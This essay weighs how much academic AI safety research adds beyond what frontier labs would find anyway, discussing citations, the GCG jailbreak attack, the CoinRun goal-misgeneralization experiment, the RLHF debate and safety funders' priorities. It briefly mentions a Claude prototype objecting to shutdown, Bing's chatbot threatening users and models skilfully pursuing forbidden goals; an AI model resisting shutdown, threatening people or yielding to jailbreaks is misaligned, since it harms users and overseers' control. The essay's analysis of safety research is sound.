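A citation proves only that researchers knew about the cited work by the time they published. They may have found it after finishing their own. Berglund and colleagues, for example, cite Anthropic's influence-function study only as separate evidence for the Reversal Curse, so the citation doesn't show that their work built on it.

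Even when a lab clearly uses an academic method, it may have been able to do without it. Without EK-FAC, for example, Anthropic might have adapted one of Google's methods or developed another. The citation shows which method Anthropic chose, but how much credit academics deserve depends on how good the alternatives were.

Academics can answer that citations miss many of the ways they influence labs. People carry ideas from one job to the next. Eric Wallace, one of AutoPrompt's five authors, later joined OpenAI and worked on making its models resist attacks. A colleague who learned from him how such attacks work would have no reason to cite a paper. OpenAI has also put Kolter on its board, where he can influence its safety decisions without writing a paper.

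Ideas can also become so familiar that people stop citing their source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". An engineer may test a chatbot with nonsense text from a standard toolkit without having read the GCG paper. This becomes more likely as an academic idea succeeds, so a fall in citations could mean either that labs have lost interest in the idea or that they use it every day.

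But a missing citation doesn't by itself show that a lab used academic work without crediting it. If citations and their absence both counted as evidence of influence, no evidence could count against it. A claim of uncredited influence needs separate support, such as a former academic on the team or outside code in the lab's tests. Anthropic's influence-function study has both former academics on its team and citations to academic work, so it is the strongest of the three cases for academic influence. For GCG, the labs' citations show that they knew about the attack and sometimes tested it, but give little evidence of how they would have managed without it.

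### Data that would do better

A survey like Teplitskiy and colleagues', but of lab researchers, would help most. It would ask about references chosen at random from their papers, so that nobody could pick flattering examples. For each reference, researchers would say when they first came across it, what they would have used instead, and how much longer their work would have taken. The last two answers would give estimates of how much the cited papers sped up the labs' research, which citation counts can't provide. The answers would still be guesses, and researchers might make their own work sound less dependent on the cited papers than it was.

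Labs could check some of those answers against their own records. Version histories show when a team added outside code such as AutoPrompt's, and whether the team's own attack already worked. Internal documents may also name academic work that the labs' published papers didn't cite. Outsiders would need the labs' cooperation, though a lab could let an independent researcher examine a few old projects without revealing current ones.

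Outsiders could repeat Bikard's comparison for AI without any help. When academics and one lab publish the same result at about the same time, other labs can cite either paper. Researchers could start with the two 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders, one from outsiders and one from Anthropic, and count how often OpenAI and Google DeepMind cite each one, and whether they do so for the method or only as background. This pair alone would prove little, since Anthropic's paper was also more detailed, which could affect how often it is cited. Collecting as many pairs as Bikard had could take years.

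## What does academic work add even when a lab would have got there?

Funders have to choose projects without the data such a comparison would provide. They may be tempted to fund only work that no company will do.

### The case for leaving it to the labs

The labs have the models, computing power and staff, and a commercial reason to find failures, because a chatbot that helps criminals or deletes a customer's files is bad for business. Outsiders struggle to compete. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The average computer science PhD student earns about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff.

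If a lab would find a failure within months, a university that finds it first has spent scarce money to find it only slightly sooner. The university's work may also free the lab's staff to make its models more powerful.

Some people in the effective altruism community conclude that experiments on current models have less counterfactual impact than theory. They argue that only a few companies benefit from a way to stop chatbots making racist remarks, and those companies will pay for it. A theory of how systems much more powerful than today's might fail could help anyone who builds one, but it earns nobody any money now. Michael Dickens applies the same reasoning beyond technical research. His review of how to make advanced AI go well focused on policy advocacy, mainly because it is much more neglected.

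Goal misgeneralization partly fits this pattern, since labs would probably have taken longer to recognize the problem than to do the experiment. Yet nobody published even the easy experiment for 20 months after Hubinger proposed it. Companies have a strong reason to find failures that their customers notice, but no customer in 2021 would have complained about an agent that ran past a coin. So the fact that an experiment is easy is poor evidence that a lab will do it soon.

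### Would training from human feedback have come anyway?

The best-documented argument about whether others would have done the same work anyway concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Although this was lab work, Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, did it for safety reasons before it had much commercial value. That raises the same question of whether the company would have developed it without him.

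In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano answered critics who thought his work had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He argued that RLHF was bound to be developed once it mattered commercially, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

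Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano answered that people were underestimating language models and would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. By the end, Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had sped up progress towards human-level AI by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

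Their evidence about the alternative to RLHF was messy. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious for insulting and threatening users. He believed, based on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF had not repeated themselves as much.

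Habryka also asked for evidence from people unconnected to Christiano. The only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano named John Schulman, who he thought had led the ChatGPT team, as someone who would have used RLHF regardless. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too. The same difficulty arises with Shah and Hubinger, who took the idea of goal misgeneralization with them to DeepMind and Anthropic. RLHF, or something about as good, would very likely have come eventually, but this evidence gives no good idea of when.

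Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because RLHF was coming anyway, or did harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. He accepted that developing something sooner can do harm as well as good, and that one has to weigh the two.

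He conceded more on whether anyone had been able to use the extra time. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could build on it, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most of these follow-ups didn't work well even on GPT-3. He had expected them to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. The objection he found most convincing was that he could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something that worked with small models.

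### What a lab's own discovery would have lacked

Researchers used the extra time that GCG gave them. Jain and colleagues were testing defences within weeks of its publication, and that work would also have started later without the university group.

Open code is a weaker argument for academics in particular, because labs also share their tools. AutoPrompt's public code gave later researchers something to build on, but the volunteers who moved the coin relied on a game that OpenAI had released for free.

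A stronger argument is that academics publish results a lab might keep to itself. If a lab had found an attack that worked on its own chatbot and its competitors', for example, it might well not have published it.

Outsiders can also check what a company says about its own products, which the company can't do itself, however good its researchers are. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Kolter could send WIRED new GCG texts that still worked, so readers didn't have to rely on the companies to learn whether their fixes had succeeded. But outsiders need access to make this kind of check. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its study of why a prototype of Claude objected to being shut down, because only Anthropic has the model and the training data.

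Universities and training programmes also supply people. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that over 80% of people who have been through the research training programme MATS now work full-time in AI safety and security, and make up a meaningful share of safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Anthropic's influence-function study, whose core researchers came from Toronto, is the clearest example among the three cases. A lab can train its own staff, but it could not quickly have produced someone who had spent years on approximations of the Hessian. However, the hiring lab may get most of the benefit, and each professor who leaves makes it harder for a university to train the next group.

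Finally, a published result reaches every lab at once. Suppose four labs would each find a weakness independently, after an average wait of two years, and each would keep it private. On average, the first lab would find it after six months, but the last would take 50 months:

24 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 50 months

These numbers are invented, and the true gap would be smaller because staff move between labs and talk to each other. Still, one lab being six months behind doesn't mean the industry is. Zou and colleagues told four companies about GCG before publishing it, so none of the four had to wait for its own researchers to find it.

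### How large is the academic contribution?

The examples so far come from research that people now recognize as important to safety. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech argued in 2020 that much more academic work helps with safety unintentionally. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. The relevant part of their output is the work that makes current systems safer, intentionally or not, and would still help with far more advanced AI.

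Leech assumed, for the sake of argument, that relevant academic work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the safety of advanced AI. Even then, if only 0.6% of what 84,000 academics do were relevant, it would be worth as much as the work of 100 specialists. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours thought there were fewer than 100 specialists in the world.

The result depends heavily on that 80%, which is a guess. One commenter, Vojta, could imagine that researchers who don't know about the risks from advanced AI do only 10% less useful work, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98% less. At 98%, the relevant share would have to be 6% to match the same 100 specialists. Buck Shlegeris, who later cofounded the nonprofit Redwood Research, thought specialists did about 70% of the work by value, which implies a much bigger discount than Leech's. Shlegeris also noticed that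 Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and he named two by specialists from 2019 alone that seemed more significant to him. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones that came to mind. Another commenter objected that by Leech's reasoning animal welfare isn't neglected either, because universities employ so many people to study animals.

The three cases support Leech better than that list does. Neither K-FAC nor HotFlip was about advanced AI, but Anthropic's study depended on a refinement of K-FAC, and GCG grew out of the line of work that included HotFlip.

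But a large contribution can still be replaceable. Leech counts academic work as relevant partly because making AI safer overlaps with making it useful, and companies will pay for anything that makes it useful. A commenter who was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics argued that every major company trying to use such models was struggling with robustness (how well a model copes with unfamiliar inputs) and had an enormous incentive to solve the problem.

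### When AI does some of the research

Labs may also be getting faster at research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. In November 2026, it reported that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On its coding and optimization tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

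That doesn't necessarily make a whole company faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. The October finding is better evidence than a remark in an interview because it rested on an internal index of progress, but things may have changed since.

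If labs do speed up, the academics' lead will shrink. Suppose a lab would have taken 18 months on average to reach a result, and AI makes the lab three times as fast. The academics' expected lead, counted over five years, falls from about 17 months to 6. Those 6 months could matter as much as the 17 did, though, if models are also improving three times as fast.

Academics can use AI tools too. If everyone became three times as fast, the academics would still publish first. But labs have better tools and can run more of them, as OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes proof. A university would need a much larger computing budget to keep up.

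Automation should help labs most with problems like GCG, where a program can score every attempt. It would have helped less with CoinRun, since moving the coin took little work and nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought of it. Faster research also doesn't let a lab check itself independently, so that reason for outside work remains just as strong.

### What funders expect labs to do

Coefficient Giving spent about $400 million on AI safety in 2025, and no other funder spent more than $60 million, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. That spring, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical research, including start-up money for new university labs.

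The guide accompanying Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) contains the clearest statement by a funder about what labs will do by default. Open Philanthropy asked jailbreak researchers to look for "competent" violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developers tried to rule out. It was less interested in failures caused by mistakes or misunderstanding, because it expected developers to fix those as they made their models more capable.

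By that standard, the agent that ran past the coin is a better example to follow than GCG. Under the guide, getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse is not enough, and accidental failures are preferable to deliberate attacks. Still, jailbreaks were among the funder's favourite topics. The funder also held conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI to a high standard, so it didn't simply favour theory on the grounds that labs neglect it. It said its choice of topics leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew.

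In 2026 the same funder put more emphasis on work that others weren't doing. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for people to found organisations that tackle "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and provide what markets won't. Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, made a similar argument about global health in an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. She said companies have little financial reason to treat diseases that mostly affect the poorest people, so donors can step in. The call for referrals, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, says that most activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. One example is security software for frontier AI companies, which one might have expected those companies to build themselves.

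Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, announced in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), gives $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, started the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models. Coefficient Giving says it looks for problems that are both important and neglected, and it was evidently willing to fund more alignment research even though labs already do it.

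The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs another large fund, the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first grants and a total of £27 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets the goals of stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Neither goal addresses who else might solve the problem. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* even suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That might lead them to duplicate the labs' work, or to do work the labs want done but haven't got round to.

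Some labs pay for this outside research. UK AISI lists Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Alignment Project's backers. OpenAI gave $7.5 million for such research and said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support approaches "that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". The funding is only modest evidence that OpenAI expects to learn something it wouldn't find by itself, because the sum is small for a company of its size and supporting outsiders is also good publicity.

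Schmidt Sciences, another backer, chooses whom to fund mainly by type of institution. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes it as focused on academic research, and reports 27 safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, with perhaps $20 million to follow in 2026. Choosing by institution makes sense if the aim is to train people and keep independent experts outside the companies, even where a lab would have produced the same papers.

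### Past credit and future grants

A funder can give GCG a lot of credit and still turn down a similar proposal. In 2023 no lab had published an automated attack search like GCG, and the companies' chatbots were vulnerable to it. Google now routinely runs automated attacks on its own models, so another general-purpose search would probably add much less.

K-FAC also contributed to Anthropic's study, but no safety funder in 2015 could have known that a faster way to train networks would help explain a chatbot's answers eight years later. Funders can support basic research in the hope of such results, but they can't predict which work will produce them. By contrast, a funder could have seen at the time that the idea for the coin experiment was public and that nobody had taken it up.

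For a new grant, it helps to find out how long an idea has been public without anyone pursuing it, and to ask lab researchers whether they plan to. Their answers may be unreliable, because a lab can drop a project or start one after hearing that outsiders have money for it.

Academic work can be worth funding even when we are confident that a lab would eventually do it. Suppose one grant has a 60% chance of producing a result worth 10 units a year, six months before a lab would, for an expected value of 3 units. Another grant is for a problem no lab will work on, with a 2% chance of a result worth 10 units a year for ten years, for an expected value of 2 units. If the two grants cost the same, the first is the better choice.
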